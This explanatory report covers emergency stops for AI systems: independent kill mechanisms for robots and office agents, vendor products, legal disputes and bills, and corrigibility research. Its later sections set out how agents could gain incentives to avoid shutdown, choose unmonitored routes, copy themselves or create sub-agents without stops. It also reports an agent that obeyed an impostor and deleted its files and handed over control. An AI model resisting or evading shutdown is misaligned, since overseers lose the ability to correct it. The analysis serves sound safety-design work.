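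A stop can also have its own remote update channel, with separate keys and a delay. The stop unit might accept a package signed by its maker, wait 14 days and install it only after the operator also signs it. The wait gives an independent engineer time to test the package, and someone who steals one key cannot install anything. But if attackers learn to exploit a newly published flaw in three days, the delay leaves the stop exposed for another 11. The second signature is essential because, if the unit installed the package unless someone objected, an attacker who blocked the connection would also block the objection.

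The best combination for the robots seems to be fixed relay logic and a receiver that technicians update at the depot, since the robots go there anyway. The delayed channel makes more sense for machines scattered over several countries. With either method, the operator should patch half the stops first and wait before patching the rest, so that one bad patch cannot disable them all.

### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

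A firm that buys a stop should ask the same questions about the product. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* reports that CrowdStrike launched the AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 for customers of Falcon Guardian, its system for monitoring AI agents. An authorised administrator can use the switch to end an agent, prevent its relaunch and cut off its network access.

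CrowdStrike's announcement says the stop works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The endpoint is the computer an agent runs on. The gateway relays the agent's traffic to models and other services, much like the office agent's proxy. At launch, the product could apparently block an agent's traffic but not yet end its program on the computer. On 1 September CrowdStrike (2026) called the gateway "pre-beta" and planned a general release for the fourth quarter.

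If the firm's AI model comes from another company, CrowdStrike's product keeps several of the elements in the table separate. CrowdStrike has its own staff, code and keys, so a faulty update from the model's supplier would not normally reach the stop mechanism.

But the stop then depends on CrowdStrike's update channel. The endpoint part will run on the Falcon sensor, the program behind the July 2024 crash. In the announcement, a customer welcomes its use of the sensor his company already has. A single program is easier to install, but a fault in it could affect both detecting a misbehaving agent and stopping it.

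Another crash like that one would also halt any agent running on the affected computers. The greater danger would come from agents running elsewhere. If a firm's security staff used Windows laptops with the sensor and its agent ran on a Linux server, the staff could lose the computers they needed to stop the agent while it kept working. A cheap precaution would be to keep one device without the sensor for sending stop commands.

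CrowdStrike's announcement does not explain how an order travels from the administrator to the sensor, but an older feature for isolating a computer from the network may indicate the route. According to CrowdStrike's *How to Network Contain an Endpoint with Falcon Endpoint Protection*, an administrator gives the isolation order in a web console, and it normally takes effect within seconds, though it may remain pending if the computer is offline. An isolated computer stays connected to CrowdStrike's cloud so that the administrator can lift the isolation from the console. The AI Kill Switch seems likely to use the same route. If it does, an outage of that cloud could delay a stop, and someone with a stolen login might be able to restart an agent.

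The block on relaunching covers a chosen computer or group of computers. A cluster manager could still start a new copy on a server outside the group, so the firm should also cancel the agent's credentials.

Before relying on the product, a buyer should find out whether a failed gateway blocks traffic or lets it through, and whether customers can delay changes to the gateway's rules. The control that customers gained over the sensor's rule files after the crash may not extend to the gateway. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists competing products, including those from Straiker, JetStream Security, Microsoft and Cisco, and buyers could ask the same questions about them.

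Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga argues in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop. A firm that uses Falcon Guardian both to identify rogue agents and to stop them should therefore have a second source of warnings, such as a bank's own alerts about unusual payments.

### A separate stop for the robots

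In this design, each delivery robot carries a stop unit, a sealed box made by a company unconnected to the robot's supplier. The unit sits between the battery and the motor controllers and contains a relay, a small processor and a two-way radio. When the relay opens, the motors lose power and the spring brakes engage.

The dispatcher orders a stop from a console that signs the command with the operator's own key. Radio masts on several rooftops broadcast the command to one robot, a district or the whole fleet, and repeat it until every targeted robot has replied. The unit has its own wheel sensor, so its reply does not depend on the driving software. The button on the robot's body opens the relay circuit without using the processor. The IEC similarly requires plants to have a manual stop that is independent of the safety system's computer, unless their safety requirements specify otherwise.

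Separation makes the stop more abrupt. The robot's specification allowed the motors to brake first, with a timer to cut the power after three seconds. If the motor controller has failed, the robot travels 6 metres in that time, twice the 3-metre limit. The stop unit therefore cuts the power at once. On wet leaves, where the brakes slow the robot at 1 metre per second squared, it stops just within the limit if the command takes half a second.

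That leaves no margin for radio delay. If the command takes one second to arrive, the top speed has to fall to about 1.6 metres a second, which gives a stopping distance of 1.6 + 1.6²/2, or about 2.9 metres.

The masts also send a short signal every 30 seconds. If the stop unit receives nothing for a minute, it sends the driving software a request to park the robot. After five minutes without a signal, it opens the relay wherever the robot is. The request travels over a wire that carries signals only out of the unit. The FBI recommends such one-way connections for data that leaves a safety system, because nothing can come back through them.

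If each mast failed 12 times a year for an average of two hours, a robot in range of only one would lose its signal long enough to stop 11 or 12 times a year. With two masts in range that fail independently, both would be down together about 2 × 12 × 24/8,760 = 0.07 times a year, or once in 15 years. A citywide power cut would affect both, so each mast needs a battery.

The stop still shares several things with the rest of the robot. Sharing the battery is harmless, because the robot stops without it. Sharing the brakes is riskier, because the robot also uses them on hills and they wear out. A jammer could block both the mobile connection and the stop radio, leaving only the button for up to five minutes. The same technicians may maintain both systems.

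The dispatcher's view of the street is harder to separate. It probably comes from the robot's cameras through the supplier's server, and if the picture freezes on an empty pavement, the dispatcher won't know to order a stop. A telephone number painted on each robot would at least let passers-by report a problem without using the supplier's equipment.

### A separate stop for the office agent

The firm can build the office agent's stop mostly from services it already pays for. The agent's program stays on its rented server. The proxy runs at a different cloud company, under an account that neither the agent nor the model's supplier can use. It holds the passwords and tokens for the mailbox, the calendar and the payment account, and relays requests to the model. The server's firewall, which the agent can't change, allows outgoing connections only to the proxy.

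Two employees have a stop account that can only close the proxy. Its login is independent of the firm's usual login service, and they can use it from a phone over the mobile network if the office connection is down. Closing the proxy cuts off the tools and the model within seconds, well inside the agent's ten-second limit. An administrator then ends the program and cancels scheduled tasks and payments through accounts that do not pass through the proxy.

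If the proxy crashes, the agent is cut off. The proxy should start up closed and open only when a named administrator logs in with a different account, so that an automatic restart doesn't undo a stop. Even a routine reboot will then interrupt the agent until someone reopens the proxy, which is probably tolerable for handling invoices.

The proxy is ordinary server software and will need security patches more often than a relay. The firm can keep it closed while installing a patch, then open it and order a test stop before the agent returns to work. If an attacker has taken over the proxy, closing it may no longer work. The firm then has to cancel the agent's access at the mail service and the bank, using administrator accounts whose credentials the proxy has never held. Those companies maintain their own systems, so this second stop adds little to the firm's work.

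Both stops still rely on the same few employees, who could all be asleep or on holiday. The stops may also unintentionally share a supplier, since Microsoft and Google each sell email, rented servers and access to AI models. If a firm buys all three from one company, a single suspended account could lock it out of its mail administration while payments scheduled at the bank go ahead. The payment account should therefore have its own administrator login at the bank, with a recovery address outside the firm's mail service.

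## Deciding who can order a stop

The robots' stop unit acts on any command signed with the operator's key, and anyone who can log in to the stop account can close the office agent's proxy. Each operator still has to decide who gets that key or login. The operator can limit the stop to its own staff, share it with the supplier, accept stop orders from the state, or connect it to a monitor that triggers it without waiting for a person.

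### Missed stops and needless stops

Perez distinguishes two ways a stop can fail: non-activation, when nobody stops a system that should be stopped, and wrongful activation, when someone stops a system that should keep running. Anyone who can order a stop will sometimes make both mistakes, but the reasons and consequences differ.

| Who orders the stop | Likely reason for missing an emergency | Effect of a needless stop |
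|---|---|---|
| Operator | Staff are asleep, or don't want to lose the day's business | One firm's work halts |
| Supplier | It can't see what the system is doing at the customer's site | Every customer's system may halt |
| State | It hears of the problem late and must find a legal power to act | A whole product may disappear, even for people who used it safely |
| Automatic trigger | Nobody foresaw this kind of emergency when setting the trigger | The system halts within seconds, perhaps several times a day |

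The state suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, cutting off customers who had nothing to do with the bypass that prompted the suspension.

Whoever holds the stop also needs to know how much suspicion is enough. Let *q* be the probability that the emergency is real, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of stopping for nothing. On average, stopping is cheaper when *qM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*F*, which is the same as:

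*q* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

Suppose a needless stop of one delivery robot costs £20 in staff time, and a missed emergency costs £20,000. The dispatcher should then stop the robot if the chance of an emergency is at least about 1 in 1,000. Needlessly stopping all 200 robots would cost £4,000, so if only one robot is in doubt, the threshold for a fleet-wide stop is about 17%. If the suspected fault arrived with the weekly update, every robot could do the same damage. The cost of a missed emergency then rises along with the cost of a needless stop, and the threshold falls again.

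When needless stops do this little harm, the operator can let almost anyone order one. Perez notes that people need no expertise to recognise danger on an escalator and no permission to press the stop button, and that pressing it is generally safe. The button on a robot's body can work the same way. The office agent is different, because a stranger can't tell whether an invoice is wrong.

Allowing everyone to press the button doesn't make anyone responsible for pressing it, as the death at the Massachusetts station showed. The operator should also name one dispatcher on each shift who has a duty to stop the robots. It should promise not to punish a stop that turns out to be unnecessary, because a dispatcher who fears a reprimand will wait for more evidence than the formula requires.

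### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the missing kill switch

In 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) treated Anthropic's influence over its model, Claude, as a danger in itself. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first leading AI developer to deploy models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

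On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered all the company's products removed from its systems within 180 days. It argued that the restrictions gave Anthropic an "operational veto" over military operations. A Pentagon official also submitted a list of ways the company could affect how a model functions, both before and after delivery.

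Anthropic replied in April with its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The company told the court that it had "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff could not log in to a Pentagon system to change or disable a running model. It said a deployed model was "static", meaning that the model did not change on its own and that Anthropic could not send it changes without the Pentagon's approval. The government also tested each model before deployment. By this account, the company's influence ended when the model went into use, and its usage policy was only a contract term that it had no technical means to enforce on Pentagon networks.

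Anthropic gave this description while arguing its own case, and the Pentagon disputed part of it, pointing to company engineers with security clearances who might have access to deployed models. Anthropic answered that only the Pentagon could grant such access and that the engineers would work under the Pentagon's supervision. If so, an update channel still existed, but the Pentagon, as operator, decided what came through it.

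The appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the sense of the 2018 law behind the designation, when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at sabotage and deception, and warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

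Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment. The ruling therefore didn't depend on whether a remote kill switch existed.

The dispute isn't over. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside a parallel designation under a narrower law that requires an "adversary". In the Washington case, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case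 Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

### What an operator needs when the supplier has no stop

If Anthropic's description is accurate, the company could not disrupt a military operation by switching Claude off, but it also could not see the model malfunctioning or disable it in an emergency. The Pentagon, or the company whose platform ran the model, would have to disable it. The designation set a 180-day deadline for removal, which suits a change of supplier but not an emergency. An operator should therefore have its own stop installed and working before it has the supplier's removed.

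The operator also has to look for stops inside the model. A trained refusal comes with the weights and can halt a task long after the supplier has lost all access. Engineers can look for a remote switch by watching a machine's network traffic, but a refusal appears only when someone asks for the refused task. Before accepting a new version, the operator should therefore test it on realistic tasks, including rare ones. For example, a test in a closed yard could show that a new navigation model won't cross a road where police have put up tape, which the operator might otherwise discover during an evacuation.

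More operators may have to provide their own stop. According to the National Law Review, the ruling is broad enough to cover ordinary commercial features. Under this interpretation, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and one that can send updates could "manipulate" the product. Suppliers that agree have a reason to give up remote access to military customers' systems.

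Removing the supplier's ability to stop the robots has a drawback, because the supplier may be the first to learn of a fault. For example, it might hear at 3 a.m. that its latest version mistakes wet kerbs for flat ground in another city, hours before the dispatcher sees anything wrong. The operator can keep its key and still benefit from that knowledge by letting the supplier send a signed warning to the dispatcher's console. If nobody answers within five minutes, the console parks the robots until a dispatcher arrives. An attacker who took over the supplier could then park the fleet, but could not start it or prevent anyone from stopping it.

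The supplier of a hosted model can always cut off the office agent. The firm still needs its own stop, because a supplier with many thousands of customers may never notice that one firm's agent is paying the wrong invoices.

### Checking that an order is genuine

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes the agent that Perez cites, which obeyed an impostor with a copied display name. The agent was wrong to accept a name that anyone can change as proof of identity, and wrong to let one person's word authorise three separate actions: shutting down, deleting its files and handing over its administrative privileges. If it had only shut down, the owner would have lost some working time, but the other two actions deprived the owner of the files and control of the agent.

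Both mistakes are easier to prevent outside the model. The robots' stop unit checks a digital signature and ignores names. The office agent's stop account can only close the proxy, so an impostor who got into it could cause only an interruption. The model should have no authority to decide who its owner is. If someone emails the agent asking it to shut down, the program can forward the message to an employee who holds the stop account.

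Operators also need to verify stop orders that come from outside. The government's demand that Anthropic take down its two models began with a telephone call, and a fraudster could make a similar call. An employee who receives one should call the authority back on a published number. Giving the authority a copy of the operator's key would be unwise, because if many operators did so, a thief who broke into one government office could halt all their systems.

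### False stops as an attack

An attacker may want a system to stop. A rival could halt the robots during the busiest week of the year, and an extortionist could halt them once as a demonstration and then demand money. If the office agent also screens invoices for fraud, a criminal might halt it just before sending a false one, hoping the employee who takes over will be in a hurry. After five false stops in a week, staff may also start clearing them without looking, or disconnect the stop altogether.

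The obvious defence is to require two people to agree, which makes false stops much rarer but genuine ones harder to order. Suppose each holder of the stop answers within a minute 90% of the time, and each holder's login has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year. If the holders are independent, the chances are as follows.

| Who must agree | No stop possible within a minute | Thieves able to order a stop, per year |
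|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 10% | 2% |
| Either of two | 1% | 4% |
| Both of two | 19% | 0.04% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.12% |

A missed emergency costs the robot fleet £20,000, and a needless stop of the whole fleet costs £4,000. With one real emergency a year, letting either of two dispatchers order a stop costs about £360 a year on average. Requiring both costs about £3,800, almost all of it from emergencies in which the second person doesn't answer. The result changes if needless stops are more expensive. At £40,000 each, letting either of two people order a stop costs about £1,800 a year, while requiring any two of three costs about £610. An AI that controls a city's water supply might justify requiring two of three, but the robots and the office agent don't.

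Holders are less independent in practice than in the table. Two colleagues may fall for the same fraudulent email or be on the same flight. The firm can reduce the risk of theft by giving each of its two employees a physical security key, which a fraudulent email can't copy. It can reduce the risk of absence by choosing employees who don't take holidays together.

A restart can wait for a second person, because a stopped system is usually safer than a running one. Each robot already needs someone beside it to release the stop and a dispatcher to restart it. The firm could ask a second employee to approve reopening the proxy after an emergency. Two people should also approve any change to the keys or to the list of people who hold them. Otherwise, a thief with one login could add an accomplice and remove everyone else.

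### When the stop acts by itself

An automatic trigger works at all hours and can act without delay, but it may act when nothing is wrong. Even a very low false-alarm rate adds up for a system as busy as the office agent. At five tool calls a second, the agent makes 144,000 calls in an eight-hour day. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless call in 100,000, it raises about 1.4 false alarms a day, or about 30 in a month of 21 working days.

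Suppose the agent attempts one harmful action a month and the monitor catches 94.7% of them, as the monitor Perez cites does. About 97% of its alarms would still be false. If each alarm shut the agent down, staff would soon learn to restart it without checking. To keep false stops to one a month, the monitor could flag no more than about one harmless call in three million.

An automatic trigger should start with a smaller action than a full stop. When the monitor flags a payment or email, the proxy can hold that one item and queue it for an employee to review. Reviewing one or two items a day takes little work. If the monitor flags, say, five calls within a minute, the proxy closes until a person reviews the case. An attacker who learns what triggers the monitor and sends the agent an email each morning to set it off will then usually delay only one action each time.

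For the robots, the operator can choose a trigger that would almost never occur by chance. Suppose the fleet normally has one hard collision a week, or λ = 1/168 an hour, and that collisions happen independently. On average, one collision would then be followed by at least two more within an hour about λ³/2 times per hour of operation, or about once in a thousand years. Three collisions within an hour are therefore good evidence of a shared cause, such as a bad update, and could halt the fleet automatically.

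Collisions on ice would also not be independent, but stopping the robots on ice is sensible anyway. Vandalism is more of a problem, because vandals could halt the fleet by kicking three robots. The operator could require the collisions to occur in different districts, which would make this harder but would delay the response to a fault that appeared in only one district.

A person must still be able to order a stop when the automatic trigger has not acted, because the trigger covers only the emergencies its designers thought of. The trigger's settings should also be stored on the separate stop equipment, so that a careless update cannot raise the limit from three collisions to three hundred.

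The two operators could divide the authority like this:

| Action | Robot fleet | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hold or stop one part | Anyone beside the robot, any dispatcher, the robot's own sensors | The monitor, for a single call |
| Stop everything | Any one dispatcher, the collision trigger | Either holder of the stop account, the monitor after repeated alarms |
| Park or pause on a warning | The supplier, if no dispatcher answers within five minutes | Any employee who uses the agent |
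| Restart | One person beside the robot and one dispatcher | One administrator, with a colleague's approval |
| Change keys, holders or triggers | Two managers | Two managers |

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez has tried to measure how often stops happen. He had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, following a protocol fixed in advance. He found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained.

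Cases where someone could have stopped the harm but nobody did were coded for what was missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly the legal or institutional authority to order a stop. For physical harms and AI agents, it was mostly the technical capacity to carry one out. The delivery robots and the office agent belong to the second group, so written rules about who may order a stop won't help their operators until they have built a stop mechanism that works.

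The 80% figure probably overstates how often people fail to stop a malfunctioning system, because a fault that someone stops within seconds may never be recorded as an incident. An account may also leave out a stop that did happen, and then neither model could find it. Using models from two laboratories protects against the quirks of one, but both learned from much the same kind of text and may misread the same accounts in the same way, which their agreement would not reveal. Whether a stop was possible is also a judgement about something that never happened. The contrast between missing authority and missing capacity is a useful guide to where to look first, but the exact proportions deserve less confidence.

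### What European law requires

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to interrupt its operation "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Article 26(5) requires the operator, which the Act calls the deployer, to monitor the system. If the operator has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay.

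The supplier therefore has to build a stop, and the operator has to use it. Neither article requires the stop to be independent of updates. The wording of Article 14 seems to allow a stop button inside the robots' driving software, even though next week's version could break it. The Act's separate robustness requirement mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures, so a strict regulator might ask for more.

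These duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet. When they do, an agent that only handles email, appointments and invoices will probably fall outside them. Neither article would then require its operator to have a stop.

### What American law requires, and the AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems, as Perez wrote in October 2026. State AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure, but don't give anyone the power to halt a running system. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. A presidential order of June 2026 acknowledges the risks of advanced models and agents but doesn't specify who may order one to stop.

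Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. His text of 13 July applies to companies that run an AI system and offer it to others through a hosted service or similar connection. The system must have earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year, and the computing power used to develop it must have cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

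The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". The term includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, an AI concealing its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records, warn affected operators where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then verify this by audit or inspection.

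A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. A court could review the order later. Disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

Confirmation followed by an independent check is the bill's best feature. Its timing is weaker, because the emergency power begins only once an incident has occurred. When there is a credible risk of an incident, the bill asks the Secretary to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down. The bill also excludes events during "structured testing", so lawyers could argue about whether the power would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

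The bill does not require the stop to be independent of updates. Its list of graduated measures includes moving an operation to a backup system or to an earlier version of the AI. Returning to an earlier version is a rollback, which usually depends on the update channel. The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company could therefore discover that its shutdown command had stopped working, leave it broken for four weeks before fixing it, and still comply.

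The bill could also conflict with the arrangement Anthropic described to the appeals court. It would require a covered company to be able to shut down its technology, but it doesn't specify whether this includes copies running on a customer's closed network. If those copies are included, Anthropic would have to build the remote kill switch it told the court it didn't have, and complying with the law might then make a Pentagon supplier a supply chain risk. Congress could avoid this by letting the operator of a closed network control the required shutdown mechanism instead.

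### What the laws leave to contracts

Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. One South Korean law, for instance, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. He found that binding duties are rare and that none of the instruments fully explains how to coordinate a stop or what to preserve afterwards. The survey covers only part of the world, and its count shows how common such provisions are but not how many systems they reach, because a narrow rule counts the same as a law that governs a whole market.

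He proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at every place where someone could halt an agent. Governments would get emergency authority to order the companies that run the underlying infrastructure to stop an agent, and regulators and independent evaluators would get enforceable access to the evidence that a stop depends on. He also wants safeguards for when a stop fails. Having stops at several places would help an operator whose main stop had broken, but they could still fail together if they all depended on one update channel.

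Until a law requires separation, a buyer can ask for it in the contract. The robot operator's contract could forbid the supplier from changing the stop unit or its keys. It could also require the supplier to disclose every route by which the supplier, or a government acting through it, can halt or alter the robots, and to warn the operator before closing any of those routes, so that the operator has time to replace any stop it relies on. The firm with the office agent has less bargaining power against a large model supplier and will probably have to accept standard terms, but it can still choose who holds the login to its own proxy.

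## Designing an AI that does not work against its own shutdown

The stops described so far act on an agent's program, accounts or power supply, so they don't need its cooperation, but they are easier to keep working if the agent does nothing to weaken them. An agent with access to its own server might copy itself elsewhere, or persuade an employee that stopping it would be a mistake. Since at least 2010, researchers have tried to describe an agent with no reason to do such things. Most of this work is mathematics about idealised agents. Perez judges that the research has made real progress but has not yet produced a robust solution.

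### Why an agent might avoid a stop

The theory treats an agent as a program that ranks possible outcomes and chooses actions likely to lead to the higher-ranked ones. An agent "prefers" one outcome to another if it ranks the first higher, whether or not it has feelings.

Suppose a delivery robot's program ranks outcomes by the number of parcels delivered. A stopped robot delivers none, so if the program can plan far enough ahead, it will rank plans in which an attempt to stop the robot fails above plans in which it succeeds, even though nobody gave it a goal of survival. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, help with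 a wide range of final goals.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, cites a mild example from video games. Agents trained to seek novelty learned to avoid dying simply because it sent them back to the start, which had become too familiar.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how much follows from the general argument. An agent may have several goals, and if one of them is to respect people's wishes, resisting a stop could leave it worse off overall. The argument therefore also needs a premise about which goals the agent has and how much each one counts. Thorstad's subject is whether agents would resist a stop meant to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The designer of a kill path needs only the weaker claim that some future systems will resist in some situations, as some current models already do in experiments,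 and Thorstad does not expect sceptics to deny this.

### The conditions for corrigibility, and utility indifference

Nate Soares and three co-authors set out the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases their conditions for a corrigible agent:

- It shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
- It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
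- It does not press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
- Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Thorstad quotes a broader list of requirements from the same authors, under which the agent must also tolerate attempts to alter it, avoid deceiving its programmers, and tend to repair a broken shutdown button.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes an early proposal, Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference (2010), in which an agent that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected from continuing. If a robot expects 8 points from the rest of its shift, it also gets 8 for stopping, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing a stop.

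Whether the robot avoids being stopped depends partly on when the program calculates the compensation. Suppose the program does this only after the robot has entered a street where the stop signal can reach it. That street is worth 5 points whether or not a stop comes, while a street without radio reception, where nobody can stop the robot remotely, is worth 6. The robot will choose the street without reception. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* identifies this incentive to avoid the button, and a related incentive for the agent to turn itself into one without a button. It suggests basing the compensation instead on what the agent would have expected if it had avoided shutdown.

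Designing for shutdown is harder when an agent can create other agents. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference works under certain conditions, including that a person stays vigilant and can still shut down everything, including any sub-agents. But an indifferent agent has no reason to prepare for a stop, so it may build sub-agents that don't obey one. If the office agent started a helper program to chase unpaid invoices, it would have no reason to give the helper a stop command. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Soares and colleagues proved that their own designs failed the condition on created agents and concluded that the problem remained wide open.

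### Learning from interruptions

An agent can also learn from its training data to avoid being stopped. Suppose the robots' supplier retrains the navigation model on records from the fleet, and staff often stop robots at one busy crossing. Using the crossing is worth 8 points if nobody interferes and 0 if someone stops the robot, which happens half the time. A training method that averages the actual results values the crossing at 4, so the new model will prefer a detour worth 6, where staff are less likely to stop it.

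In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong treat a stop as an interruption that forces the agent to change its behaviour. According to a summary by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, some training methods still find the behaviour that would be best if nobody interfered, provided that interruptions are not too frequent.

Q-learning values a situation by the best action available there, whichever action the agent actually took. In the example, it would still value the crossing at 8, because moving on remains the best action even when staff prevent it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes such agents as behaving as if they will always act optimally in future, so they effectively disregard the possibility that someone will change their software.

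This result concerns what an agent learns from being stopped, so an agent that can work out what the stop is for and plan around it needs a different remedy. The robot operator can still use the result by asking the supplier whether the training records include stopped journeys and how the training method scores them.

### Deferring because the agent is uncertain

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that an agent should let people switch it off because it is unsure what they want. In their off-switch game, an agent considering an action can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or defer. Deferring means announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the agent off. The agent's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

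Suppose the office agent can pay an invoice early to get a discount. Paying is worth £10 to the firm if the invoice is genuine and loses £20 if it is false. The agent puts the probability that it is genuine at 0.6. Its choices are then worth, on average:

- Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring to an infallible employee: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the employee blocks the payment only if the invoice is false. The paper proves more generally that if the human always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

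Real employees sometimes decide wrongly. If this happens with probability *e*, the employee approves a genuine invoice with probability 1 − *e* and a false one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*, which is better than switching off as long as *e* is below 6/14, or about 0.43. Above that, the agent switches itself off, because paying the invoice would lose money on average.

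Suppose an update raises the agent's confidence that the invoice is genuine from 0.6 to 0.95. Acting is then worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so the agent defers only if *e* is below about 0.095. Above that, it pays the invoice without asking.

| Agent's confidence | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Defers while *e* is below | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 0.43 | Switches itself off |
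| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 0.33 | Acts without asking |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 0.095 | Acts without asking |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 0.02 | Acts without asking |

An update that makes the agent more confident can therefore weaken its deference without changing anything a programmer would recognise as a safety feature. It can also make the loss of deference more dangerous, because an agent that didn't trust the employee would have switched itself off before the update but makes the payment after it.

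Greater confidence is harmless if it is justified. If 95% of invoices are genuine and the employee is often wrong, the firm does better when the agent doesn't ask. But if only 60% are genuine, as before, and the employee errs 10% of the time, an overconfident agent that pays without asking loses the firm an average of £2 per invoice, while deferring would have earned it £4.60. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

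Whether an agent accepts shutdown depends as much on its opinion of the human as on its confidence in itself. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible. The same reasoning could lead an agent to disregard a tired employee who tries to shut it down.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that ordinary training may also make people look less reliable than they are. Suppliers commonly train language models on people's choices between two answers, without letting them say that the answers can't be compared. Someone who has to choose between incomparable answers may choose differently the next day, and the model treats the inconsistency as error. Benavoli and colleagues prove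 that deferring to people is never the best choice for an agent that sees them as error-prone and has no doubts about its own estimate of what they want.

The original game is also limited to a single decision, in which the human's use of the switch is the agent's only source of new information. If the agent had another source, it might disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the mathematics to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. In a later version that Nayebi describes, the human and the agent each see only part of the situation, and giving the human more information can make the agent less willing to wait.

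Asking also takes time. At a confidence of 0.95, deferring to an infallible employee is worth only £1 more than acting, so an agent that expected the delay to cost more than £1 would not ask.

### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved three theorems about why it is hard to design a useful agent that people can shut down. In Thorstad's restatement of the first, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Suppose people press it 50% of the time if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent tries to prevent them and 90% if it encourages them. If the agent values staying on at 10 and shutdown at 0, the expected values are 5 for leaving the button alone, 9 for prevention and 1 for encouragement. If it values shutdown more than staying on, the order reverses. Only an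 agent with no preference between staying on and shutting down has no reason to influence whether people press the button.

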